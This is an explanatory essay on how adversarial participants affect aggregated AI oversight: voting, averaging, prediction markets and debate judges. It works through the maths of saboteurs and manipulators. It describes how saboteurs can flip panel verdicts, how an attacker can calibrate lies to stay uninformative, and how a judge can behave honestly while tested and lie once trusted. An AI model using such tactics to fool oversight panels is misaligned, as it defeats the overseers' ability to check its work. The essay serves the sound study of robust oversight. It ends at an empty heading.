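# Can adversarial participants make aggregated AI oversight more accurate?

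## Combined verdicts and the kinds of adversary

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, such as whether an answer is right, whether a program does what its user asked for, or whether an action was safe. Often several people or AI models each give an opinion, and a fixed procedure, called the aggregation rule, combines those opinions into one verdict. The rule can be a vote, an average, a market price or the ruling of a judge who has heard a debate.

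An adversarial participant in an oversight process wants a particular verdict regardless of the truth, or wants a wrong one. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, gave a mathematical model in which a trader who tries to distort a market price can make that price more accurate on average. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, have since studied adversaries in markets whose traders are all language models. How far Hanson and Oprea's result applies matters to anyone who runs an oversight process and cannot vouch for every member.

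Overseers combine opinions because single opinions fail in systematic ways. Human reviewers are expensive, and the language models that stand in for them have biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers they wrote themselves. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a lone model judge as a single point of statistical failure, since its biases pass uncorrected into every score. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, known as scalable oversight. A reviewer who could not find an error alone may still recognise it when someone else points it out.

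### Four ways to reach one verdict

Suppose a language model has written a program for a competition problem, and the overseers must decide whether the program contains an error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments on such cases, using 976 coding problems with automated tests as the final authority. Most real work has no such tests, but here they make it possible to compare a verdict with the truth.

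In a vote, each reviewer answers "error" or "no error" and the majority wins. The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the panel grows. With reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But independence is a strong assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families and found that they made many of the same mistakes on the same items. The effective number of judges was about two, meaning that the nine models together carried about as much information as two independent judges would.

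With averaging, each reviewer states a probability that the program contains an error instead of casting a vote, and the rule reports the mean. The mean reflects differences in confidence that a vote would discard, such as the difference between 0.55 and 0.99. It also gives more influence to anyone who reports an extreme number. In a panel of five, a reviewer who switches from 0.9 to 0 lowers the mean by 0.18, which may be enough to change the verdict even if the other four agree.

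In a market, participants bet by trading a contract, issued by the overseers, that pays 1 dollar if the program contains an error and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.6, a trader who puts the probability of an error at 0.8 expects to gain 20 cents on each contract bought, while a trader who puts it at 0.5 expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with money to spend expects to profit from further trades. That is why, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, practitioners often read a price of 0.7 as a probability of 70%. This reading is approximate, because richer traders move the price more and cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their own estimate. The market also needs a trusted way to settle the contract afterwards, in this case by running the tests.

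Small markets often lack a partner for every trade, so a program called an automated market maker stands ready to sell contracts on either side. Begin and colleagues used a common version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which sets the price of the "error" contract at

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b))

where q₁ and q₀ are the numbers of "error" and "no error" contracts sold so far. The constant b fixes the liquidity, that is, how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. At their setting of b = 100, a trader who wants to move the price from 0.50 to 0.75 must buy about 110 contracts for about 69 dollars. If the program does contain an error, the trader gains about 41 dollars. If it does not, the whole 69 dollars is gone.

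Under the last rule, a judge decides. One debater argues that the program contains an error, another argues that it does not, and a person or a weaker model reads the exchange and rules. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for one answer and nobody argues the other side. Elasky and colleagues used a looser format, in which a proposer defends its own program and a critic may attack it or agree with it. A judge can disregard a participant altogether, unlike a vote count or a mean. However, a debater's discovery does not improve the verdict unless the judge sees that it is genuine. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) centres its argument on this limit.

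Overseers can also stack these rules. Carro and colleagues had groups of three to seven judges vote or deliberate after reading a debate.

### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. For a price or an average, one first turns the number into a verdict, for instance by declaring an error whenever it exceeds 0.5. This share can be high even for a judge who never catches an error. In the coding experiments of Elasky and colleagues, one of the models solved 74% of the problems on its own, so a judge who approved everything it wrote would be right about three-quarters of the time. They therefore used a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and on faulty programs.

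Squared error measures how far the price is from the true outcome. If x is 1 when the program contains an error and 0 otherwise, a price p has squared error (p − x)², and lower is better. An adversary can affect squared error and the share of correct verdicts differently. A manipulator is an adversarial participant who trades to move the price and not only to profit. Suppose the program contains an error and a manipulator pushes the price from 0.90 to 0.60. The verdict is still "error", so the share of correct verdicts does not change, but the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16. A push from 0.52 to 0.48 makes the verdict wrong but raises the squared error by only 0.04.

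A bet can move a market's price without making it less accurate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in several hundred real markets and found traces of them in the prices 60 days later. This shows that a bet's effect on the price can last, but it doesn't by itself show how much accuracy the markets lost, because some random bets move the price towards the truth.

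Much of the disagreement about manipulators depends on which cases one averages over. Average, or ex ante, accuracy is what one should expect across all the cases and adversary's goals that might arise. Accuracy in one case, after the adversary has acted, can be far worse. In an invented example, ten markets each have a squared error of 0.16. A manipulator's presence attracts better-informed traders, and the error falls to 0.09 in nine of the markets, but in the tenth the manipulator wins and the error rises to 0.36. The mean error still falls to about 0.12. This pattern is compatible with Hanson and Oprea's result, which concerns average accuracy. An overseer who grades thousands of programs can tolerate an occasional large error, but one who must decide once whether to release a dangerous system may not be able to.

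### Four questions about an adversary

An adversary's effect on a verdict depends partly on whether it knows the truth, whether its role is public, whether others know which way it is trying to move the verdict, and whether it is penalized for being wrong.

| Adversary | Knows the truth? | Role public? | Direction known? | Pays for being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed manipulator | No | Others may suspect one | Often not | Yes, through trading losses |
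| Informed saboteur | Yes, within its ability | No | No | In a market, yes; in a vote, no |
| Assigned debater | Often | Yes | Yes, but not which side is false | Only if a lost debate costs it something |
| Devil's advocate | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, against the leading view | No |
| Corrupted judge | Not necessarily | No | Sometimes | No |

The uninformed manipulator wants the price to reach a particular level but has no evidence about the program. The informed saboteur works out the right answer and then backs the wrong one. Begin and colleagues directed their malicious traders to bet against the truth, but the traders could only bet against what they believed was true. The model they used answered about 70% of the questions correctly when working alone, so a copy that bets against its own best answer will back the right one by mistake about 30% of the time.

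An assigned debater is adversarial even when its side is true, because it would have argued just as hard for the false one. The judge knows this and knows each debater's goal, while a panel usually knows less about a saboteur. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model assigned the false side of a historical claim debated a truthful opponent before three jurors, who privately reported their beliefs before and after the debate. A devil's advocate is a group member who openly argues against whatever the group is inclined to believe, and who may turn out to be right.

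The corrupted judge fits the definition least well because it may have no goal. Acharya and colleagues describe judges whose malformed output makes the software record a score of zero on every attribute. This happened on 33% of one benchmark's multilingual prompts for the smallest of their 13 models. Other judges rate nearly everything at the top of the scale. Acharya and colleagues analyse such failures as if an opponent had been free to choose the false scores. This is a sensible precaution because a false score shifts an average by the same amount whether or not anyone intended it.

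Unlike votes, markets make participants pay for being wrong. If the true chance of an error is one half, the trader in the earlier example, who spends 69 dollars to move the price from 0.50 to 0.75, loses about 14 dollars on average. A counter-trader, a participant who profits by moving a distorted price back towards the truth, can restore the price to 0.50 and earn the same 14 dollars on average. In a vote, the saboteur pays nothing to cast its ballot, and nobody earns anything by cancelling it.

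The penalty disappears if the adversary can influence how the contract settles. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied contracts that paid 1 dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. After the contracts launched, net order flow for Bitcoin rose by about half in the last ten seconds before settlement, and part of the resulting price movement then reversed. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made a total of 8.2 million dollars in the windows that showed signs of manipulation. These traders did not have to predict the outcome, because they could change it by trading Bitcoin. The equivalent in the coding example is a trader who can change the tests.

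### The Policy Analysis Market

The question of manipulation became public in 2003. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, where members of the public would trade forecasts of political instability, military activity and other conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a news conference on July 28. They spoke mostly about morality and waste, according to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). But Wyden also asked why terrorists would not place bets to "mislead American authorities about their plans", given that DARPA would not know who the traders were. The Defense Department cancelled the project the next day. Dorgan (2003) repeated that the market had "invited manipulation" in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter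 to the Washington Post.

The risk of manipulation was one of several objections to the programme, and probably not the decisive one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, recalls that the Senate had already voted to cut the programme's funds over privacy concerns about a different project. He also says the senators were wrong to claim that people would have bet on individual terrorist attacks, though he acknowledges that a sample screen on the website mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat. His team had taken manipulation seriously from the start, had begun laboratory experiments on it, and had planned to limit individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

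*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) gave a first version of the theoretical answer eight months after the cancellation. Hanson's argument, as he later summarised it in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, treats manipulators as noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the true answer. This did not quite address the senators' worry, because Wyden's terrorist knows his own plans and bets against them, which makes him an informed saboteur.

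### Harmless, helpful, or worth adding

People in this debate often conflate three claims about adversaries. The weakest is that an adversary does no harm, meaning that the verdict is about as accurate with it as without it. Studies usually support this claim by failing to find a difference, which is weak evidence if the study is small. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory studies can typically run only a few markets, which makes the effect of manipulation hard to identify.

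The claim that an adversary helps is stronger, because it requires a measured improvement over the same process without the adversary. Much depends on whether that baseline still includes an advocate. When debate beats consultancy, the result shows that adding an opponent helps a judge who is already hearing from an advocate, but the judge might do no better than with no advocate at all. Elasky and colleagues add that consultancy looks artificially weak when experimenters force the consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse.

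Neither claim establishes that an overseer should add an adversary on purpose. The adversary would have to help more than another use of the same money or computing time, such as adding another honest reviewer. In the coding and logic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a single critique from a model that was free to agree recovered most of the benefit of a full debate. *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that wealthy interests with a political agenda would be good for markets on climate change, but those manipulators join on their own and lose their own money. An overseer who plants a manipulator has to cover its losses, which go to the other traders. The overseer could instead pay those traders directly, as the Policy Analysis Market team had intended to do with a $50,000 subsidy.

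## Votes and averages: why an added adversary usually lowers accuracy

Voting and averaging don't reward anyone for correcting a saboteur, so the effect of adding one is mostly arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists competence and independence among the premises of Condorcet's theorem. A saboteur violates competence, and judges who share their mistakes violate independence.

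### Adding saboteurs to a vote

If five judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, at least three of them are right, and so the majority is right, in 83.7% of cases. Suppose two saboteurs then join who know the right answer and always vote against it. A correct verdict now needs four of the seven votes, and all four must come from the original five judges. That happens only 52.8% of the time, well below the 70% accuracy of a single honest judge.

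Adding two honest judges instead would have raised accuracy to 87.4%. An overseer who cannot remove the saboteurs would need about eight more honest judges to make up for them, since thirteen honest judges and two saboteurs reach 83.5%.

Feld and Grofman (1984) point out in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that new members can make a majority more accurate even if they are less accurate than the old ones. In the example, two newcomers can change the verdict only when the original five split three to two. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. The five judges split three to two for the right answer in 30.9% of cases and for the wrong one in 13.2%, so the newcomers have more chances to overturn a right verdict than to correct a wrong one. Each must be right about 60% of the time to keep the panel's accuracy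 from falling. Two judges who toss coins lower it to 79.3%, even though they intend no harm.

### Reversing a vote that is usually wrong

A judge who is wrong more often than right is still useful to an overseer who knows this, because the overseer can read its vote in reverse. The general rule gives each judge a weight equal to the log-odds of its being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the judge's probability of being right. The overseer adds the weights of the judges who vote "error", subtracts the weights of those who vote "no error", and declares an error if the result is positive. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes. The proof assumes that the judges err independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the overseer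 knows every p.

A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, enough to outvote two of the 70% judges but not three. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote for "error" counts the same as a 70% judge's vote for "no error". *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also treats a negative weight as equivalent to reversing the voter's vote, although its analysis keeps every weight positive.

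Reversing the saboteurs' votes can improve accuracy a great deal. Suppose the two saboteurs, like the malicious traders of Begin and colleagues, can only vote against their own best guess, so their votes are right 30% of the time. Adding these votes as cast lowers the five judges' accuracy from 83.7% to 69.8%. Reversing them first raises it from 83.7% to 87.4%. The adversaries then do improve the verdict, but only as much as two honest judges of equal ability would.

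The overseer has to estimate each judge's p from cases with known answers. Berend and Kontorovich show that when p is estimated this way, no single rule is best for every possible set of abilities. For short track records they analyse a simpler weight, the judge's observed share of right answers minus one half. It also turns negative for a judge who has been wrong more than half the time, but it cannot take full advantage of one very good judge. A saboteur can exploit either weight by answering honestly while the overseer is testing it and lying once its weight is positive.

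Crowdsourcing projects, which pay many people to label data, face this problem routinely. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sorts annotators into an honest and an adversarial group, estimates the adversarial group's error patterns, condenses that group's answers into one set of labels, and combines this set with the honest group's answers. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a simulation with 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though their results varied more from run to run as the number of saboteurs grew. A weighted majority vote, which helps only if the weights are roughly right, deteriorated fastest and fell below a plain majority vote at about 30% saboteurs.

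### When the adversary expects to be reversed

An adversary who expects the overseer to reverse its votes should lie only some of the time. Suppose the overseer knows which judge is the adversary and how often it lies. If the adversary is right 30% of the time, the overseer reverses its votes, and if it is right 60% of the time, the overseer counts them as they stand. The adversary's votes are uninformative only if it is right exactly half the time. The overseer then gives them zero weight, and the verdict is as accurate as it would have been without the adversary.

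Usually the overseer knows less than this. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) studies a network of sensors that each report whether a signal is present. An attacker controls some of the sensors, and the overseer knows what share but not which ones. If the share is half or less, the attacker does best by having its sensors always lie, even when the overseer knows this strategy. Any given report is still more likely to come from an honest sensor, so the overseer cannot gain by reversing it.

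If an attacker controls exactly half the sensors, constant lying leaves the overseer with only its prior belief about how common the signal is. With more than half, constant lying would backfire, because the overseer could reverse all the reports. The attacker's sensors should then lie just often enough to make the reports uninformative. For example, an attacker with 80% of the sensors can have each sensor it controls flip 62.5% of its reports.

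Constant lying is not always the best attack when the attacker does not know how the overseer combines the reports. In one example from Kailkhura and colleagues, the signal is present 90% of the time and the attacker wants to maximise the error rate of the individual reports. Its best strategy is to have its sensors always report "absent", even though this makes them right 10% of the time.

The threshold of one half assumes that the attacker's sensors know no more than the honest ones. Saboteurs who know the truth can destroy a panel's value with fewer members. If honest judges are right with probability p and a share α of the panel is always wrong, a randomly chosen vote is right with probability (1 − α)p. This falls to one half when

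α = 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest judges are right 70% of the time, the critical share of saboteurs is two-sevenths, or about 29%, as in the seven-member panel above. It rises to 44% if honest judges are right 90% of the time.

### Averages and the breakdown point

An average is more vulnerable to extreme reports than a vote is. Suppose four honest reviewers put the probability of an error in a program at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so both the mean and the median are 0.75. The table shows what happens as saboteurs who report zero join the panel.

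| Saboteurs added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The median shifts slowly until there are as many saboteurs as honest reviewers, and then it can change abruptly. Statisticians describe this difference between the median and the mean with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an adversary must control to push the result arbitrarily far. On an unlimited scale, one false report can move the mean any distance, however many honest reports there are, but no minority of false reports can do this to the median. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so here a saboteur can shift the mean only by a limited amount.

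The truncated mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024) proved in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that this rule has the smallest possible worst-case regret when error is measured by absolute distance from the truth. A rule's regret is how much larger its error is than that of an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. The proof assumes that experts give yes-or-no reports and that up to k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see all the honest reports and collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The regret depends on the adversaries' share of the panel, not their number, so enlarging a panel does not protect it if the share stays the same.

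Their result holds only up to a certain share of adversaries. For honest experts who are right 70% of the time, with both answers equally likely, their formula gives a limit of two-sevenths, the same as the critical share above. Above that limit, the best rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer. A breakdown point of one half can therefore make a panel look safer than it is, because the verdict may stop being informative at a much smaller share of adversaries than is needed to push it arbitrarily far.

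Guo and Kong also found that adversaries can make the best rule easier to find. For squared error, they could write down an exact formula for it only when the panel contained adversaries. But the regret still grows with the adversaries' share.

Guo and Kong tested several rules for combining the answers of 100 image classifiers, each of which decided whether a picture belonged to a given category, such as cats. They then added adversaries who always contradicted the honest majority. Averaging did well against a few adversaries but much worse against many. A majority vote stayed at about 96% accuracy, because the honest classifiers were right so often that the vote had a large margin. If 90 of 100 honest classifiers are right about a picture, it takes more than 80 adversaries to change the result. When a few added classifiers answered at random instead, plain averaging even beat the rule they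 had derived for the worst case, because that rule was too cautious.

### Robust panels of language models

Acharya and colleagues applied these ideas to panels of language models in June 2026. Each judge scores an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so the researchers needed a median for lists of numbers. They chose the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single attribute, it is the ordinary median. To compute it, a program starts from the mean, gives less weight to judges far from the current estimate, recalculates, and repeats until the estimate settles.

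Working with lists lets the rule catch some errors that it would miss if it checked each attribute separately. Suppose the true score is 2.5 on each of two attributes, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty judge reports 0 and 5. Either score alone could be an honest opinion, but together they lie far from what the other judges report.

Acharya and colleagues used 13 models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and three benchmarks of rated answers. They formed panels of three and replaced up to 50% of the individual scores with false ones. Each false score therefore removed an honest one, unlike adding an adversary to an intact panel. The table compares the root-mean-square errors of the geometric median and the plain mean, in points on the rating scale.

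| False scores | Geometric median against plain mean |
|---|---|
| Far outside the scale | Error of 9.2 against 4,951, with 40% of scores false |
| Each attribute at the top or bottom of the scale, at random | Error of 1.18 against about 1.45, with 30% false |
| All zeros, or the mirror image of the true scores | Within about 0.3 points of each other |
| The true scores plus unbiased noise | Plain mean slightly better |
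| None | Geometric median up to 6.4% worse, typically about 1% |

The largest improvement, in the first row, is the least useful in practice. That benchmark uses a scale from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 is as useless as one of 4,951. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have removed nearly all of these false scores. The improvement of about 19% in the second row is a better guide to how much the method helps, because every false score there was within the scale.

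The near tie in the third row is partly due to the small panels. A panel of three can withstand one false score but not two. When 30% of scores are false, at least two of the three are false in about 22% of cases. If two judges report zero, the geometric median is also zero, whereas the mean is still a third of the honest judge's score.

In the test with unbiased noise, all the rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose. The replacements were the reference scores with moderate random errors, and they were evidently better than the real judges' scores. Acharya and colleagues conclude that robust rules are worth using despite their small drawback, because biased failures are the ones to worry about. Using robust rules is a reasonable default, but they can only limit the damage from a biased member, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a panel gains from having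 one.

### Nine judges and two votes

So far the honest judges in the worked examples have made independent mistakes. When they share mistakes, the effective number of judges falls below the size of the panel. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of N has an effective number of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly when the errors are correlated. The effective number is N when r = 0 and one when r = 1, and it approaches 1/r as N grows.

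Kohli measured r for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding any number of similar models would not raise it above about 2.6.

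The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may be poor questions, since no answer had the support of half the annotators on 22 of them. But the judges' errors were about as correlated on a benchmark with clearer answers, where they chose the better of two responses.

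The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first set of items, at 71.8%, and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two similar sets. An overseer can rely on the best judge only if it has enough known answers to identify it. Removing a single judge raised accuracy for six of the nine judges, mostly by less than one point. The usual remedies helped little. The stable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and that expected from independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different developers did not ensure independence either, since each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different companies. The same formula applies to language models that trade in a market or sit on a jury after a debate.

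Shared errors can protect a panel from saboteurs. If five judges always vote alike and are right 70% of the time, two saboteurs can never overturn their verdict, so the panel's accuracy stays at 70%. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are much more accurate as a panel without saboteurs, but adding two saboteurs lowers the panel's accuracy to 52.8%.

### Could an adversary break up shared errors?

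An adversary can look like an improvement to a panel whose members tend to make the same mistakes. Its errors may correlate negatively with everyone else's, which lowers r and raises the effective number of judges in the formula.

The formula for the effective number of judges is misleading when one judge is an adversary. In the extreme case, if a second judge always votes against the first, their errors have a correlation of −1 and the formula gives an effective number of 2 / (1 − 1), which is infinite, even though every vote ends in a tie. This happens because the formula measures how steady the average vote is, and here the average is always one half. The formula measures information only if every judge leans towards the truth.

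In an unweighted vote, a saboteur who is always wrong can never help, whatever the correlations, because another wrong vote cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. An adversary can also be right exactly when the panel is wrong, so that its errors are perfectly negatively correlated with the panel's. If two such adversaries joined the five independent judges from the earlier example, they would wait for the judges to vote and then oppose the majority, which would make them right in the 16.3% of cases where the judges fail. They would reverse every three-to-two verdict, correcting the 13.2% of cases that were wrong by one vote and ruining the 30.9% that were right by one vote, so accuracy would fall from 83.7% to 66.1%.

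An adversary who is mostly wrong could still help if its few right votes fell on close calls and its wrong votes fell where the panel's margin was too wide for them to change the result. A saboteur has reason to do the opposite. Always voting against the majority would raise accuracy only on a panel whose narrow majorities are usually wrong, which can happen when its members share a bias. In Kohli's first set of items, 116 verdicts split five to four, and the majority was right on about 54 and wrong on 62. Reversing all of these would have gained at most eight items in 1,000, and only if the minority had been right every time the majority was wrong.

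An honest judge whose mistakes differ from the others' helps much more. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5 and close roughly half the accuracy gap.

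## How a manipulator can make a market price more accurate

A market, unlike a vote, rewards people for correcting distortions, and Hanson and Oprea built their model on this difference. They added a manipulator to a market in which the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants, called its target. They found that the average target has no effect on prices. But more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises informed traders' profits and so gives more people a reason to become informed. In their 2004 draft, they made the stronger claim that uncertainty does increase accuracy.

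Their model adapts an earlier one that Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, developed to explain how private information gets into prices.

### Kyle's model of an informed trader

Kyle's market has three kinds of participant. An insider knows the true value of a contract. Noise traders place random orders. Market makers take the other side of every order and set the price. They see only the sum of the orders, so they cannot tell how much came from the insider. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value.

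Suppose the contract pays out according to a program's score on a long series of tests. Before trading, everyone expects a score of p₀. True scores vary around p₀ with standard deviation sᵥ, the noise traders' total order varies around zero with standard deviation sᵤ, and both follow a normal distribution. The market makers then move the price in proportion to the total order y:

p = p₀ + λy

The constant λ is the price impact, the amount by which one more contract moves the price. It is small in a liquid market.

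An insider who buys x contracts expects to pay p₀ + λx for each of them. If v is the true value, the expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). At that point the insider's own buying has pushed the price, on average, half of the way to the true value. Buying more would raise the price of every contract by too much to be worthwhile. The market makers know that the insider reasons this way, and the value of λ that makes their estimate correct is

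λ = sᵥ / (2sᵤ)

If sᵥ and sᵤ are both 1, λ is 0.5. When the true value is one unit above p₀, the insider buys one contract, the price rises by half a unit on average, and the insider expects to gain 0.5.

If the noise doubles, λ halves, because the market makers attribute more of any order to chance. The insider responds by buying twice as much, which doubles the profit and moves the price as far as before. The price's mean squared error, which Kyle calculates as the variance in the value that remains once the price is known, is sᵥ²/2 in both cases, so noise doesn't change the price's accuracy in this model.

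### Competition between informed traders

The price becomes more accurate if several people know the value. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, solved the model for any number of informed traders. When n of them know the value exactly, the best order for each, given what the others do, is

x = (v − p₀) / ((n + 1)λ)

Together they push the price n/(n + 1) of the way to the true value. They would all earn more if they all bought less, but a trader who held back alone would mostly leave profit for the others. Competing firms produce more than a monopolist would for the same reason. The market makers' best choice of λ is now √n·sᵥ/((n + 1)sᵤ), which gives two results:

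remaining variance = sᵥ² / (n + 1)

profit of each informed trader = sᵥsᵤ / ((n + 1)√n)

The noise sᵤ appears in the formula for profit but not in the one for remaining variance, so if the number of informed traders is fixed, more noise raises their profit without changing the price's accuracy. The table gives the figures for sᵥ = 1.

| Informed traders | Remaining variance | Profit of each, noise 1 | Profit of each, noise 2 |
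|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

These formulas cover a single round of trading. In Kyle's version with many rounds, the insider spreads the orders out to avoid revealing the information too early, and the price reaches the true value only at the end. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews later work on several insiders. If they all know the value, they reveal it much faster than one insider would, but if each holds a different piece of evidence, they may trade cautiously and wait for the others to reveal theirs.

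### Noise that pays for information

In a chapter of *Information Markets*, Hanson describes two ways traders respond when they expect more noise. They place larger orders for any given amount of information, which can at best cancel the extra noise. They also put more effort into finding information because there is more money to win, and this extra information makes the price more accurate than before.

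In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders choose how much effort to put into gathering information, and some trading can be irrational. A simplified version without either feature is enough to show the mechanism. In this version, anyone can pay a fixed 0.19 to learn the true value exactly, and people do so as long as the trading profit covers the cost.

With noise of 1, two traders become informed. Each earns 0.24, and a third trader would lower each one's profit to 0.14, less than the cost. With noise of 2, four traders become informed and earn 0.20 each, while a fifth would lower each one's profit to 0.15. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the number of informed traders and cuts the remaining variance from 1/3 to 1/5.

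Accuracy improves in steps because traders enter one at a time. The noise has to reach about 1.32 before a third trader can cover the cost, and 1.90 before a fourth can. If the noise rises from 1 to 1.2, the two existing traders earn more and the accuracy does not change. In a market with many informed traders, the steps are small, and the number of informed traders grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the noise. Eight times as much noise therefore brings the market to about four times as many informed traders and cuts the remaining variance to about a quarter.

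Hanson adds that markets with more noise trading tend to be more accurate in practice. This is weaker support than it seems, because a subject that attracts casual bettors probably also attracts researchers and published evidence.

### Adding the manipulator

Now add an uninformed manipulator with a target T. It cares about its trading profits, but it also suffers a loss of k times the squared gap between the price and the target:

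loss = k(p − T)²

The constant k measures how much the manipulator cares about the price. The other traders know k and the average target, T̄, but not the target itself. The target is unrelated to the true value.

The market makers expect an order of some size z̄ from the manipulator, so they respond only to the difference between the actual orders and this expected order. If the manipulator orders z contracts, it expects the price to be p₀ + λ(z − z̄). It expects to lose λ(z − z̄)z on its trades, because it pays λ(z − z̄) more per contract than the contract is worth on average. It chooses z to make this trading loss and the loss from missing its target as small as possible in total, which requires

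2z − z̄ = 2k(T − p₀) − 2kλ(z − z̄)

Averaging both sides over all the targets the manipulator might have gives the expected order, z̄ = 2k(T̄ − p₀). Subtracting that average from the equation leaves the unexpected part of the order:

z − z̄ = k(T − T̄) / (1 + kλ)

Only this part moves the price, and it depends on how far the target is from what traders expected. The expected target T̄ cancels out. If everyone knows a company wants the price one unit too high, the market makers discount its purchases, and the price does not move on average.

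The company also cannot stop buying without lowering the price. With k = 5 and an expected target one unit above p₀, the market makers expect an order of ten contracts. If the company orders nothing, they treat the missing purchases as bad news and lower the price by 10λ. The company therefore keeps buying just to hold the price where it would have been if nobody had suspected manipulation. It loses nothing on average on these expected purchases, because it buys at a fair price.

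The unexpected part of the order is unrelated to the true value, so it acts exactly like extra noise. If the target has standard deviation s_T, the total noise s is given by

s² = sᵤ² + (k·s_T / (1 + kλ))²

If ordinary noise is 1, k = 5 and s_T = 0.69, the total noise is 2 when four informed traders are in the market, and λ is 0.2. This reproduces the entry example, with the manipulator providing the extra noise. If everybody knows the manipulator's target exactly (s_T = 0), the manipulator adds no noise and attracts no new traders, so accuracy does not change.

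The manipulator also pays for most of the improvement. The four informed traders earn 0.80 in total, 0.60 from the manipulator and 0.20 from the ordinary noise traders. Without the manipulator, the noise traders lost 0.47 to two informed traders, so they are better off when the manipulator trades.

An overseer who had to cover the manipulator's losses could get the same accuracy for less by paying the informed traders directly. With noise of 1 and four informed traders, each earns 0.10 from trading, so a payment of 0.09 would cover the rest of the 0.19 cost of research. The four payments total 0.36, compared with the manipulator's loss of 0.60. However, the overseer would need to check that the people it paid had done the research, whereas trading profits go only to those who know something.

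### Averages and single cases

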